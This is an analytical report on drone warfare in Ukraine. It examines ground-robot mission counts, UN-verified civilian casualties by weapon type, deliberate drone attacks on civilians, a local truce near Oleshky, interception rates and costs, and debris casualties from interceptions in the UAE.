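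The number of missions does not measure the number of lives saved. As an illustration, the 3rd Assault Brigade's 300 tons in a month would be about 12,000 loads if soldiers carried 25 kilograms each, but only 600 if pickups carried 500 kilograms each. How the cargo would have moved without ground robots would have varied by position. Heavy drones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions, so the robots might have replaced drones on some missions. Some cargo might not have been delivered at all, leaving soldiers with fewer batteries or thinner shelters.

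CSIS's estimates imply that Ukrainian casualties fell by 7,000 to 9,000 a month in early 2026, when robots averaged about 11,000 missions a month. To account for the whole fall, each mission would have had to prevent roughly 0.6 to 0.8 casualties. That could happen if every robot replaced several porters on a very dangerous walk, but an army could hardly have kept sending porters while losing them at that rate. Robots probably account for only part of the fall, if it was that large.

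Claims about how many soldiers robots replaced are also hard to interpret. 24 Канал reported that machines had effectively replaced about 6,000 infantry in the Third Army Corps' autumn offensive near Lyman. The entire Ukrainian military recorded about 60,000 robot missions in September and October. Even if the corps had carried out all of them, that would be only about ten missions in two months for each soldier supposedly replaced. The 6,000 may include several porters for each robot load, or soldiers whose work was done by aerial drones, but the figure can't be used to estimate how many of them would have been hit.

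All the Ukrainian mission figures come from one side in the war, which wants to show foreign partners and its own recruits that it protects soldiers. Units also have a reason to count missions generously. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) explained that they log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield information system, and earn points to spend on equipment. A unit might split one delivery into two, or send a robot along a route safe enough for a truck. dev.ua's *In six months, the Armed Forces of Ukraine carried out over 50,000* (2026) noted that the number of units that use robots and report on them has also changed. Better reporting may therefore account for some of the growth.

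There are some signs that the mission counts are checked, since units earn points only for confirmed missions and the ministry has revised its figures slightly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gave 25,143 for August, seven more than the later count. Padding also can't easily explain a tenfold rise in less than a year, especially as Ukraine was buying thousands of robots. But a log of successful missions leaves out the failures. It would record the rescue of the trapped soldier as one mission and omit the six lost robots.

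## Verified counts: civilians in Ukraine and Russia

Robots may have spared some soldiers, but attacks have hurt more civilians every year since 2023. From January to October 2026, HRMMU, the UN mission that verifies civilian casualties in Ukraine, recorded 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured. Compared with the same months of 2025, deaths rose 39 percent, injuries rose 68 percent, and total casualties rose 63 percent. The total was more than twice that of the same months of 2024.

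| Period | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, from 24 February | About 8,500 | About 12,700 |
| 2023 | 1,974 | 6,651 |
| 2024 | 2,088 | 9,138 |
| 2025 | 2,514 | 12,142 |
| 2026, January to October | 2,957 | 17,218 |

The yearly totals for 2023 to 2025 come from HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). The 2022 figures are the running total in HRMMU's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) minus the totals for 2023 to 2025 and early 2026. They are approximate because they include later corrections to other years.

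For Ukrainian civilians, 2026 is the worst year only among those after 2022, although The Insider's *2026 is already the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians* (2026) described it as the worst since the full-scale invasion began. In 2022 the front moved quickly through towns and cities, and neither army had many short-range drones. Armies can clearly kill civilians on a huge scale without these drones, so drones have to be judged by what they changed from 2023 onwards.

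### How a casualty enters the count

On 2 November 2026, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, including an underground shelter where people had gathered to receive aid. Two weeks later, Ukrainian authorities announced that 72 people had died and four were missing. According to HRMMU's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), the mission had by then confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians and was still checking who the victims were and whether they were civilians or soldiers.

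The totals increase gradually as staff finish checking such cases. HRMMU first reported 274 killed and 1,763 injured for May 2026, then raised the figures to 282 and 1,794 a month later. That increase of about 2 percent is far too small to explain a 63 percent rise.

Even the corrected totals are minimums, because staff cannot check every case. The trend is most reliable in government-held areas, where HRMMU can visit attack sites and interview survivors.

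### What each weapon added

| Weapon, October 2026 | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |

In October, glide bombs killed more people than short-range drones but hurt slightly fewer. Aircraft release these bombs from a distance, and they fly to the target on fitted wings.

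News reports often merge these categories. Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026) called drone attacks the primary driver of the rise in casualties in the first half of 2026. HRMMU attributed the rise largely to long-range attacks, a category that combines drones with missiles. It publishes a separate total for short-range drones but not for long-range ones, so its totals don't show how many civilians long-range drones hurt.

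In the first half of 2026, short-range drones caused 2,855 civilian casualties, 1,126 more than a year earlier. Long-range weapons caused about 3,900, according to the monthly updates, an increase of 60 percent, or about 1,450. Casualties from all weapons rose by 2,518, so these two categories account for practically the whole increase, and short-range drones for a little under half of it. Glide bombs, artillery and mines together caused about as many casualties as a year earlier.

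Glide bombs harmed many more civilians in the summer. Air-dropped bombs killed 105 civilians and injured 753 in July, more than twice June's toll, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). *At least 15,000 civilian casualties documented in Ukraine in 2026* (Pieder, 2026) reported that glide bombs had killed or injured nearly 2,500 civilians in eight months, 62 percent more than the year before. If that figure compares the same months of each year, glide bombs caused about 950 more casualties than the year before, a little under a fifth of the total increase up to August.

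By October 2026, short-range drones accounted for little of the rise in civilian casualties. That month had 1,149 more casualties than October 2025. Short-range drones caused 448 casualties that month, about 90 more than their monthly average of about 356 in the second half of 2025. Long-range weapons caused 1,285, up from a monthly average of 427 in 2025. Unless October 2025 was an unusual month, long-range weapons account for about three-quarters of the increase.

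### Short-range drones since 2024

In 2024 short-range drones killed 226 civilians and injured 1,528. In 2025 they killed 577 and injured 3,288, according to Babel's *UN* (2026), an article on HRMMU's yearly figures. The monthly toll then kept rising until July 2026.

| Month, 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
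| February | 52 | 222 | 29% |
| March | 66 | 369 | 31% |
| April | 80 | 481 | 34% |
| May | 64 | 539 | 30% |
| June | 89 | 588 | 30% |
| July | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| September | 87 | 475 | 23% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 19% |

These are the figures HRMMU first published. The March numbers come from UNITED24 Media (2026) and the September numbers from EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026).

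July's 821 casualties are the highest monthly toll from this weapon since the invasion began. Its share of casualties had already peaked in April, because other weapons were hurting more people too. The monthly toll fell by 45 percent between July and October. Fewer people may have been living or travelling within range, and Dengi.ua mentions anti-drone nets and patrols that shoot drones down along the roads. The counts don't show how much any of these factors contributed to the fall.

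About one in seven civilians hit by a short-range drone dies, whereas Ukrainian intelligence claims that most Russian soldiers hit now die. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since HRMMU also counts lightly injured civilians, while soldiers with similar injuries may go unnoticed. But the gap fits the medics' accounts of how much survival depends on reaching a hospital, which is usually easier from a town than from a trench in the kill zone.

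### Did drones replace more dangerous weapons?

If precise weapons spare civilians, fewer people should be hurt where drones take over from artillery. The yearly totals allow a rough test.

| Civilian casualties (killed and injured) | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 1,754 | 3,865 | +2,111 |
| Long-range weapons | 3,100 | 5,125 | +2,025 |
| Everything else, such as artillery, aerial bombs and mines | 6,372 | 5,666 | −706 |
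| All weapons | 11,226 | 14,656 | +3,430 |

Short-range drones may have partly replaced other weapons, since the toll from those weapons fell by 11 percent. But for every one fewer casualty from those weapons, there were about three more from short-range drones. Excluding long-range weapons, which mostly hit distant cities, total casualties rose by about 1,400.

This is evidence against the precision argument, but it isn't conclusive. Fighting may have been heavier in 2025, and without drones the armies might have fired more shells into the same towns. But people also kept leaving the front-line areas. If fewer civilians lived within range, the danger to each of them grew faster than the totals did.

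### Cars, bicycles and ambulances

HRMMU's 2025 bulletin *Deadly Drones* examined 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Russian attacks in government-held territory caused 89 percent of them. The bulletin describes what many of the victims in that territory were doing when they were hit.

| Where the drone hit them | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
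| On foot, on a bicycle or on a moped | 83 | 638 |
| In a private vehicle | 81 | 328 |
| On a bus | 18 | 141 |
| In an ambulance or while giving emergency help | 2 | 34 |

The staff interviewed survivors, visited some of the most dangerous places and worked out the locations of more than 100 videos from Russian FPV drones in Kherson region. In some of these videos, pilots scanned a wide area and seemed to attack the first moving vehicle they found. In others, they followed a bus along its usual route and dropped a munition through the ventilation window in its roof. A 68-year-old man told the mission that when a drone followed his car, he got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, and the pilot then dropped a shell on him.

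These four groups make up about half of the casualties in government-held territory. The bulletin doesn't establish that pilots deliberately targeted all the other casualties, some of whom may have been near a soldier or a military vehicle.

Human Rights Watch (2025) investigated attacks in the city of Kherson. In one, a small commercial drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, for almost 300 metres as she cycled to an appointment. It dropped a munition that injured her neck, leg and rib. A Telegram channel affiliated with the Russian military later posted the drone's video with a caption calling her a Ukrainian soldier. The video shows that the pilot could see her clearly, but the caption could be either a lie or an unchecked assumption.

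*Killzone* (Poberezhnyi, Harary and colleagues), from the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, covers a longer stretch of front, roughly 400 kilometres along the lower Dnipro. It draws on 39 interviews with survivors and witnesses, local records and daily monitoring of attack reports. The region has some of the highest civilian casualties from drones in Ukraine, even though the river separates the two armies and the fighting is less intense than elsewhere, which should give pilots more time to check a target.

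Poberezhnyi and colleagues counted at least 313 civilians harmed by drones in the city of Kherson between March and May 2025. In March the city faced 600 to 700 drone attacks a week. If that pace continued through May, about one civilian was harmed for every 27 attacks. The other attacks hit soldiers, buildings or empty vehicles, or failed.

The Institute for the Study of War searched across the whole front and collected reports by Ukrainian officials of 117 FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025, including 47 in Kharkiv region and 27 in Donetsk region. This is good evidence that the practice isn't confined to Kherson. But the collection is a poor guide to how often such strikes happen in each place, because it includes only one in Kherson region, where HRMMU has recorded many more casualties than a single strike would explain.

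### Technology or intent?

An FPV pilot can see who is at the target up to the last second, which an artillery crew usually can't do, so the pilot should hit fewer civilians. This reasoning doesn't apply to most long-range drones, which have no pilot watching.

One explanation for the harm is that Russian pilots or their commanders intend it. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Ukraine made close to three million FPV drones in 2025 and Russia about two million, yet Russian drones hurt far more civilians. If the technology were to blame, Ukraine's drones should have done at least as much damage. The institute argues that the attacks serve a military purpose, because a settlement is easier to infiltrate or capture once its residents have fled. According to EconoTimes, a UN commission of inquiry similarly found that Russian units had deliberately targeted civilians along more than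 300 kilometres of the Dnipro's right bank, and that their campaign amounted to crimes against humanity, including murder and forcible transfer.

Russian statements support this explanation. Telegram channels have declared a "red zone" reaching about 2.5 kilometres inland from the river, in which pilots will attack any person or vehicle they see. HRMMU couldn't verify who ran the channels it reviewed, but the institute traced similar warnings to the official channel of Fobos, a drone group in a Russian motor rifle division. A pilot who follows such a rule doesn't use the camera to distinguish farmers from soldiers.

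The comparison between the two armies is weaker than it looks because it doesn't account for how many civilians live within reach of each army's drones, and because HRMMU can investigate much more easily on the Ukrainian side. Russian channels also publish videos of their attacks, while HRMMU found no public footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied territory. HRMMU did find that by April 2025 short-range drones had killed 61 civilians and injured 282 in occupied territory, many of them in cars and buses that showed no sign of military use. On one day in December 2024, drones attacked two public buses in the occupied city of Horlivka. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN signals major rise in Ukraine-Russia war civilian deaths, injuries* notes that both governments deny targeting civilians.

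The other explanation is the drones themselves. A crew with a few expensive shells has little reason to fire them at one cyclist, but a drone that costs a few hundred dollars makes such an attack affordable. Drones with longer range can also reach more towns. A pilot whose battery is running low and who has found no military target may prefer hitting something to losing the drone for nothing. That could be one reason some pilots attacked the first vehicle they saw.

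Pilots probably also mistake some civilians for soldiers. HRMMU found evidence of Ukrainian soldiers in unmarked cars and of Russian soldiers in civilian clothes and civilian cars, which makes real civilians look suspicious. Men made up about two-thirds of the civilians hit by short-range drones, compared with 50 to 55 percent of those hit by other weapons in Kherson region. The mission suggested that pilots may assume men are soldiers. Men may also spend more time outdoors or driving, where they are more exposed to drones. Most of those killed on buses, where a pilot can't choose among the passengers, were women.

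Mistakes can't explain attacks on marked ambulances, or a second munition dropped on a wounded couple who had been gathering hay. They also don't excuse an attack on someone whose status is unclear, because the laws of war require attackers to presume that person is a civilian.

Cheap production and longer range better explain the growth in civilian harm, because nothing suggests that Russian pilots became twice as willing to hit civilians in 2025. Orders and attitudes better explain why clear video protected so few people. Human Rights Watch blamed the warring party and noted that drones can be used lawfully, but it also warned that cheap drones make unlawful attacks easy for any armed group to copy. A government that hopes precise drones will spare civilians has to control whom its pilots may attack, in addition to giving them clear video.

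### The ceasefire near Oleshky

In late October 2026, both armies stopped attacking around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town across the Dnipro from Kherson where about 2,000 residents remained without enough food or medicine. The US first lady, Melania Trump, mediated the truce so that a convoy could bring supplies and take out people who wanted to leave. *Oleshky Evacuees Reach Ukrainian-Controlled Territory Amid Local Ceasefire as Russian Strikes Continue* (Kopaleishvili, 2026) reported that the two sides later extended the truce to the whole Kherson region.

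The truce began on 27 October. By 30 October it had held for 75 hours without a violation, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. It lasted until the night of 1–2 November, the longest local pause since the invasion, according to CNA's *Ukraine evacuates civilians from parts of Kherson region* (2026). While it held, HRMMU recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, though mines continued to cause some. Russia kept attacking elsewhere, and on 29 October it struck the railway station in Dnipro, killing at least 15 people.

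The city of Kherson had 111 civilian casualties in October, down from 458 in July. If all 111 came in the 26 days before the truce, that is about four a day, so the truce probably prevented about 21 more in the month's other five days. That is a small part of the fall from July, and HRMMU was right to say only that the truce may have been partly responsible.

Attacks resumed within days. By 5 November regional officials had reported one civilian killed and 13 injured since the truce ended, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). That is close to the city's casualty rate before the truce, although the new count covers the whole region and HRMMU hadn't verified it.

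Both armies still had their drones during the truce, and their commanders could evidently stop crews from using them against people. That makes it hard to argue that the harm is an unavoidable result of having so many drones at the front. The truce can't be used to work out how many earlier attacks were deliberate, because it would have stopped mistaken attacks too. It also stopped artillery and bombs, so the fall in harm can't be attributed to the pause in drone attacks alone.

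Ukraine says Russia used the pause to bring in troops. Katola (2026), in *Russia used the Oleshky truce to bring in troops, Ukraine says*, reported that an estimated 1,300 people were still in the town three weeks later, short of food, medicine and firewood. If armies expect their enemies to reinforce during a truce, they will be slower to agree to another.

### Civilians in Russia and occupied territory

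Russian authorities reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured inside Russia in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many casualties as a year earlier. Casualties in Ukraine rose by 37 percent over the same period, from a much higher base. Russia reported another 79 killed and 601 injured in July, according to UN News' *Ukraine* (2026). HRMMU couldn't confirm these numbers because it had neither access nor detailed public information. It often can't tell whether the people reported killed were civilians, or which weapon hit them.

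The gap between claims and verified cases is just as wide in occupied territory. In October 2026, Russian statements about individual incidents added up to at least 90 people killed and 306 injured there. HRMMU verified 12 killed and 18 injured, about 8 percent of the claimed casualties. According to the same statements, at least 59 people were killed and 402 injured in Russia.

If every Russian claim of civilian casualties for October were accurate, adding them to the verified cases in government-held Ukraine would give a total of about 3,200. Government-held areas would account for 73 percent of that total, compared with 99 percent of HRMMU's verified count for Ukraine. These totals cover all weapons, so they don't show which army's short-range drones hit more civilians.

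Russia has an interest in publicising civilian victims of Ukrainian attacks, and its reports could include soldiers. They could also omit deaths that Russia has missed or concealed. Frontliner noted that public information from occupied areas is becoming scarcer and that HRMMU believes the true toll could be significantly higher. The mission verified fewer casualties in occupied areas in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but it is unclear whether fewer civilians were harmed or less information was available.

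### Mines and unexploded drones

Some of the harm comes after the drone has flown away. In early 2025 local officials and medical staff in Kharkiv and Kherson regions told HRMMU that drones had begun scattering anti-personnel mines in populated areas. These mines lie on the ground until a sensor sets them off. On 9 March 2025 one exploded in a residential yard in Kharkiv region and killed at least three people. Photographs that Human Rights Watch found on Telegram show four small mines fixed to the underside of a commercial drone.

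A drone can lay mines on a particular street or garden path far from any known minefield, and can bring more after a team has cleared them. Paul Heslop of the UN Mine Action Service told UN News that some drones carry submunitions that explode after a delay. Drones that fail to explode are also dangerous. When one hit an apartment building at night without going off, emergency crews evacuated the residents, made it safe and let them return within two hours. Sometimes people find the remnants before any crew does. In May 2025 HRMMU recorded a man killed in Kherson region, and a father and daughter injured in Dnipropetrovsk region, as they inspected or tried to remove pieces of drones on their property.

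Mines and other explosive remnants killed 17 civilians and injured 78 in May and June 2026, about 2 percent of all civilian casualties in those months. HRMMU doesn't separate mines dropped by drones from those laid by soldiers or artillery, so the share of these casualties caused by drone-dropped mines is unknown. The present toll is also a poor predictor of the eventual one, because many of the most contaminated places are now nearly empty and more people will walk through them when the fighting ends and families return.

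## Interception and damage records: what drone defences stop, what falls, and what gets through

By October 2026, long-range weapons were hurting more Ukrainian civilians than any other type of weapon, although Ukraine was shooting down about three-quarters of the Shahed-type drones launched at it. These interceptions are combat between machines, since the attacking drone has nobody aboard and the weapon that destroys it often doesn't either.

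Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones between January and late October 2026, according to *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). About 248,000 were fixed-wing aircraft, 125,000 were multirotors and 35,000 were Shahed-type drones. Units record each hit on video, and Brave1, a government technology cluster, verifies it. Many of these drones were probably unarmed scouts, and others would have missed or hit only equipment, although the ministry wrote that every destroyed drone potentially saves lives. The Shahed-type drones are the easiest to connect with harm to people, because Ukraine publishes how many Russia launches and how many Ukrainian forces stop.

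### What it costs to stop a drone

Ukraine defends itself against drones in layers. Radar and microphones detect an approaching drone, and a shared command system passes its position to whichever defence is best placed to attack it. That may be a fighter jet, a helicopter, a missile battery, a truck with a machine gun, a jamming unit or the crew of an interceptor drone. On 23 November 2026, a Ukrainian brigade said that a ground robot had also shot down a jet-powered Shahed (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). If one layer misses the drone, another may be able to attack it further along its route.

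The layers differ enormously in price. Air Force Times (2026) gave these figures:

| Weapon | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Patriot missile | More than $3 million |
| NASAMS missile | Slightly more than $1 million |
| Shahed-type drone | As little as $35,000 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000–$5,000 |

A defender who fires a Patriot missile at a Shahed spends about 85 times what the attacker spent, but one who uses an interceptor drone spends less than the attacker. At the same prices, the 100,000 interceptor drones Ukraine built in 2025 cost about as much as 100 to 170 Patriot missiles.

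Each successful interception costs more than a single interceptor drone, because many interceptors miss or never find a target. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) put the success rate at more than 60 percent, which would mean spending about $5,000 to $8,000 on each drone destroyed. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief at the time, said interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four sorties. The council's higher rate may leave out flights on which the pilot never reached a target. Even if every sortie used up an interceptor, each success would have cost $13,000 to $21,000, still less than a Shahed.

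Comparing prices in this way leaves out whatever the drone was about to hit. A $3 million missile is well spent if it saves an apartment building full of people. The greater problem is that Ukraine has few such missiles, and one fired at a cheap drone isn't available when a ballistic missile arrives. Russia exploits this shortage. Its large attacks usually begin with hundreds of attack drones and decoys that saturate the defences, according to a report by the Royal United Services Institute in London, covered by Breaking Defense (2026). Cheap interceptors protect people from drones, and may also protect them from missiles by saving the expensive weapons for those.

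### The share destroyed by interceptor drones

By the end of winter 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about 30 percent of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed, according to a statement by Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko released by the air force's press service (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Around Kyiv, they accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down in February. The national figure also includes other kinds of drone, so the two figures differ in the targets they cover as well as the area.

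The share has almost certainly risen since, but no precise national figure is available. In May 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, told reporters that the percentage of Shaheds shot down by interceptors had doubled in four months, UNITED24 Media reported, but he didn't give the percentage. Cherevashenko's 30 percent can't be used as the starting figure because it covers all drones, not just Shaheds, and a different month. *Counter-UAS industry briefing (2)* (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026) gave 68 to 70 percent for interceptors that spring, but its wording could mean either their share of all kills or the success rate of their missions.

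Most interceptor pilots still steer by hand, and Cherevashenko said that finding enough crews was a bigger problem than building enough drones. To counter interceptors, Russia has begun fitting some attack drones with infrared lamps to blind the pilots' cameras and others with air-to-air missiles. These missiles hurt nobody directly when they destroy an interceptor, but they could also kill a helicopter crew.

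### How many get through

In March 2026 Ukraine reported stopping 5,833 of 6,462 drones, a little over 90 percent. Other sources put the rate closer to 80 percent, according to Butterworth-Hayes. The difference sounds modest, but it doubles the number of drones that get through:

Drones that get through = drones launched × (1 − share stopped)

| Drones launched in a month | Share stopped | Number that get through |
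|---|---|---|
| 6,462 | 90.3% | 629 |
| 6,462 | 80% | 1,292 |
| 12,924 | 90.3% | 1,258 |
| 12,924 | 80% | 2,585 |
| 12,924 | 95.1% | 629 |

If Russia launches twice as many drones and Ukraine stops the same share, twice as many get through. To keep the number getting through at 629, Ukraine would have to stop about 95 percent. A government can therefore truthfully announce a steady or even rising interception rate while its people are in more danger.

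Russia launched more Shahed-type drones at Ukraine over the course of 2025, and a larger share got through. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 2,629 launches and 90 hits in January, and 5,131 launches and 886 hits in December. At January's hit rate, December's launches would have produced about 176 hits. Anokhin attributed the change to targets closer to the front, antennas that resist jamming, and cameras and modems that let Russian operators steer around defences.

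His "hits" are best read as drones that Ukraine didn't stop. In every month of his table, hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches, so there is no separate category for drones that crashed by themselves or landed in a field. About 40 percent of the drones launched in the last quarter of 2025 were decoys, cheap aircraft that mostly carry no explosives. A decoy that gets through usually does little damage, but it may have drawn away an interceptor that could have stopped an armed drone.

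Anokhin's figures show that defences can stop a larger share of drones when many arrive at once than when fewer do. On the night of 26–27 December, Russia launched 519 drones and 25 got through, less than 5 percent. On days with 100 to 200 launches, the share that got through sometimes reached 40 or 50 percent. Larger attacks contain more decoys, and their drones often fly deep into Ukraine, past several layers of defence, whereas smaller attacks tend to hit places near the border. Even when few drones hit anything, a large attack may serve its purpose by exhausting the defences before missiles follow.

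### Faster drones

Ukraine's interception rate recovered from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). Russia responded with jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

A basic Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, while the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 reach 500 to 600. The Sting, a widely used Ukrainian interceptor, has a top speed of a little over 300 kilometres an hour and a range of about 25 kilometres. A basic Shahed covers that distance in eight minutes, and a Geran-4 in three. The Sting can catch a basic Shahed from behind but has to meet a Geran-4 head-on, so to intercept a Geran-4 its crew needs an earlier warning and a much better estimate of the route.

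The effects were small at first but large by October. The share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell from 90.1 percent in June to 86.8 percent in July, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, calculated that this let through 160 more drones. In October, Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones, almost exactly as many as in March, but 1,614 got through, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). That is more than two and a half times March's 629.

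The true increase in armed drones was probably even greater, because October's figures leave out decoys and March's probably include them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shahed-type drones and decoys stopped. Adding those decoys would raise October's interception rate from 75 percent to at most 82 percent without making anyone safer.

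Ukraine has since become much better at stopping jet-powered drones, but Russia has also launched more of them.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched | Share stopped | Got through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, to about the 26th | 2,730 | 55% | About 47 |
| October | About 4,070 | 66% | About 45 |
| One week in late November | About 1,110 | 77% | 36 |

Between September and late November, the share of jet-powered drones that got through fell by about half, from 45 to 23 percent, but the number that got through each day fell by only about a quarter. The September figures come from Zelenskyy, as reported by Fenbert (2026) in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The October launch figure is derived from the ministry's count of 2,688 drones destroyed, and the November launch figure from the 255 drones that got through, as reported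 by Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, said the rate had reached at least 80 percent. He called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation". He also said Ukraine stopped 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. The General Staff had reported lower figures of 89 percent for October and 91 percent for the late November week.

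According to Drapatyi, F-16 fighter jets shoot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys. So faster attack drones have brought pilots back into a job that interceptor drones had been taking over, and those pilots also need scarce air-to-air missiles.

### The missiles behind the drones

High interception rates for drones can hide very low ones for ballistic missiles, which fall on their targets at several times the speed of sound. In June 2026 Ukraine stopped 89 percent of all Russian drones and missiles but only 40 percent of the ballistic missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026). The rate then collapsed. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung compared three large attacks, aimed mainly at Kyiv:

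| Night, 2026 | Share of ballistic missiles stopped | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 44% | At least 11 |
| 2 July | 17% | 30 |
| 6 July | 0% | At least 21 |

Ukraine stopped 95 to 100 percent of the cruise missiles on the same nights. The foundation took this as a sign that Ukraine was running out of the interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles. The interception rate for ballistic missiles stayed low from September to November, when Ukraine stopped only 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8 percent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). These figures imply that about 300 got through.

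A Shahed typically carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, and a missile carries up to ten times as much. The 1,614 Shaheds that got through in October could have carried about 80 tonnes. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says* (2026) reported that Russia also fired about 150 ballistic missiles that month. The roughly 140 that got through could have carried up to 70 tonnes. Because the UN counts drone and missile victims together, nobody can tell how many of October's casualties better drone defences could have prevented.

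### How many people interception protects

In October, about 1,800 long-range weapons got through, counting Shaheds and the larger missiles. HRMMU recorded 177 civilians killed and 1,108 injured by long-range weapons that month, which gives a rough estimate of one death and six injuries for every ten weapons that got through.

If the 4,859 Shaheds that Ukraine destroyed had been as harmful, on average, as the weapons that got through, they would have caused about 3,500 more civilian casualties in one month, including nearly 500 deaths. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because the average includes ballistic missiles, which are deadlier than drones. But preventing even a third as many casualties each month would be a large benefit to people in Ukrainian cities.

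The estimate also assumes that Russia would have launched as many drones at an undefended country. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026) notes that Russia has to send more drones at each target because Ukraine shoots so many down. Suppose Russian planners want ten drones to reach a power station. They launch 100 if Ukraine stops 90 percent and ten if it stops none, and the power station suffers the same damage either way. The 90 interceptions would have saved nobody at that power station, but Russia would have lost 90 drones that it could have used against nine other undefended targets.

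Interception therefore protects people mostly by limiting how many targets an attacker can hit. Its value depends on how many drones the attacker can build. In September, Zelenskyy said captured documents showed Russia planning to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

### Falling debris in the Gulf

When a defender shoots down a drone or missile, the debris lands somewhere under the flight path and can hurt people who were never near the target. The warhead may explode in the air, or fall with the engine and unburnt fuel. If the defender used a missile, pieces of that fall too.

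After the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf countries that host American forces. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shot down most of those aimed at it. By 3 April it had reported intercepting 2,583 weapons (475 ballistic missiles, 23 cruise missiles and 2,085 drones). By then, 203 people in the country had been injured.

Airwars (2026), a group that investigates reports of civilian harm, records that debris killed Ismail Salim Khan on 17 March. Khan, a 47-year-old grandfather from Pakistan, dug trenches for electricity cables in Abu Dhabi. When an alert sounded, the 25 people working with him ran to a concrete shelter. Khan was the last one outside, about 20 metres from the shelter, when a piece of metal hit him.

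Airwars found that interception debris killed an Indian and a Pakistani and injured three others on a street in north-eastern Abu Dhabi on 26 March. On 3 April, debris injured seven Nepalis and five Indians in the Ajban area. Airwars also recorded that a debris fire stopped work at the Habshan gas plant the same day, so interceptions can damage infrastructure as well as harm people.

These files are weak evidence about drones. Officials said the debris in both fatal incidents came from ballistic missiles, and the Ajban debris came from an attack with both missiles and drones. Drones made up about four-fifths of the weapons the UAE intercepted, but none of the three deaths can be traced to a drone. A ballistic missile is much heavier than a Shahed and falls much faster, so its debris is probably more dangerous. Airwars also grades responsibility for the incidents as "contested", because the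 fatal piece might have come from the Emirati interceptor.

Sixteen of the 18 people killed or injured in the three incidents came from India, Pakistan or Nepal. This doesn't prove that migrant workers faced a higher risk than Emiratis, because foreigners make up most of the UAE's population and three incidents are a small sample. But Khan's case shows how they could. People who work outdoors hear the same alert as office workers but have further to run for shelter, and they may be the only ones still outside when the debris lands.

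The death toll was low for such a heavy attack. By 26 March, Iran had fired more than 2,185 drones and missiles at the UAE. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National counted eight civilians, two Emirati helicopter pilots and a military contractor killed. A week later, a Nepali newspaper put the total at only eight, so the count is uncertain. If every weapon had got through and killed people at the same rate as those that reached Ukraine in October, about 215 civilians would have died.

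That comparison is crude. Ukrainians have had years to learn when to take cover, and Russia often aims at cities. Iran may have aimed many of its weapons at air bases, where fewer civilians would have died. But more than a sixth of Iran's weapons were ballistic missiles, a higher proportion than Russia fired in October. Debris would have cancelled the benefit only if the Iranian weapons were about one twenty-fifth as deadly as the Russian ones, so interception very probably saved many more people in the UAE than the debris killed.

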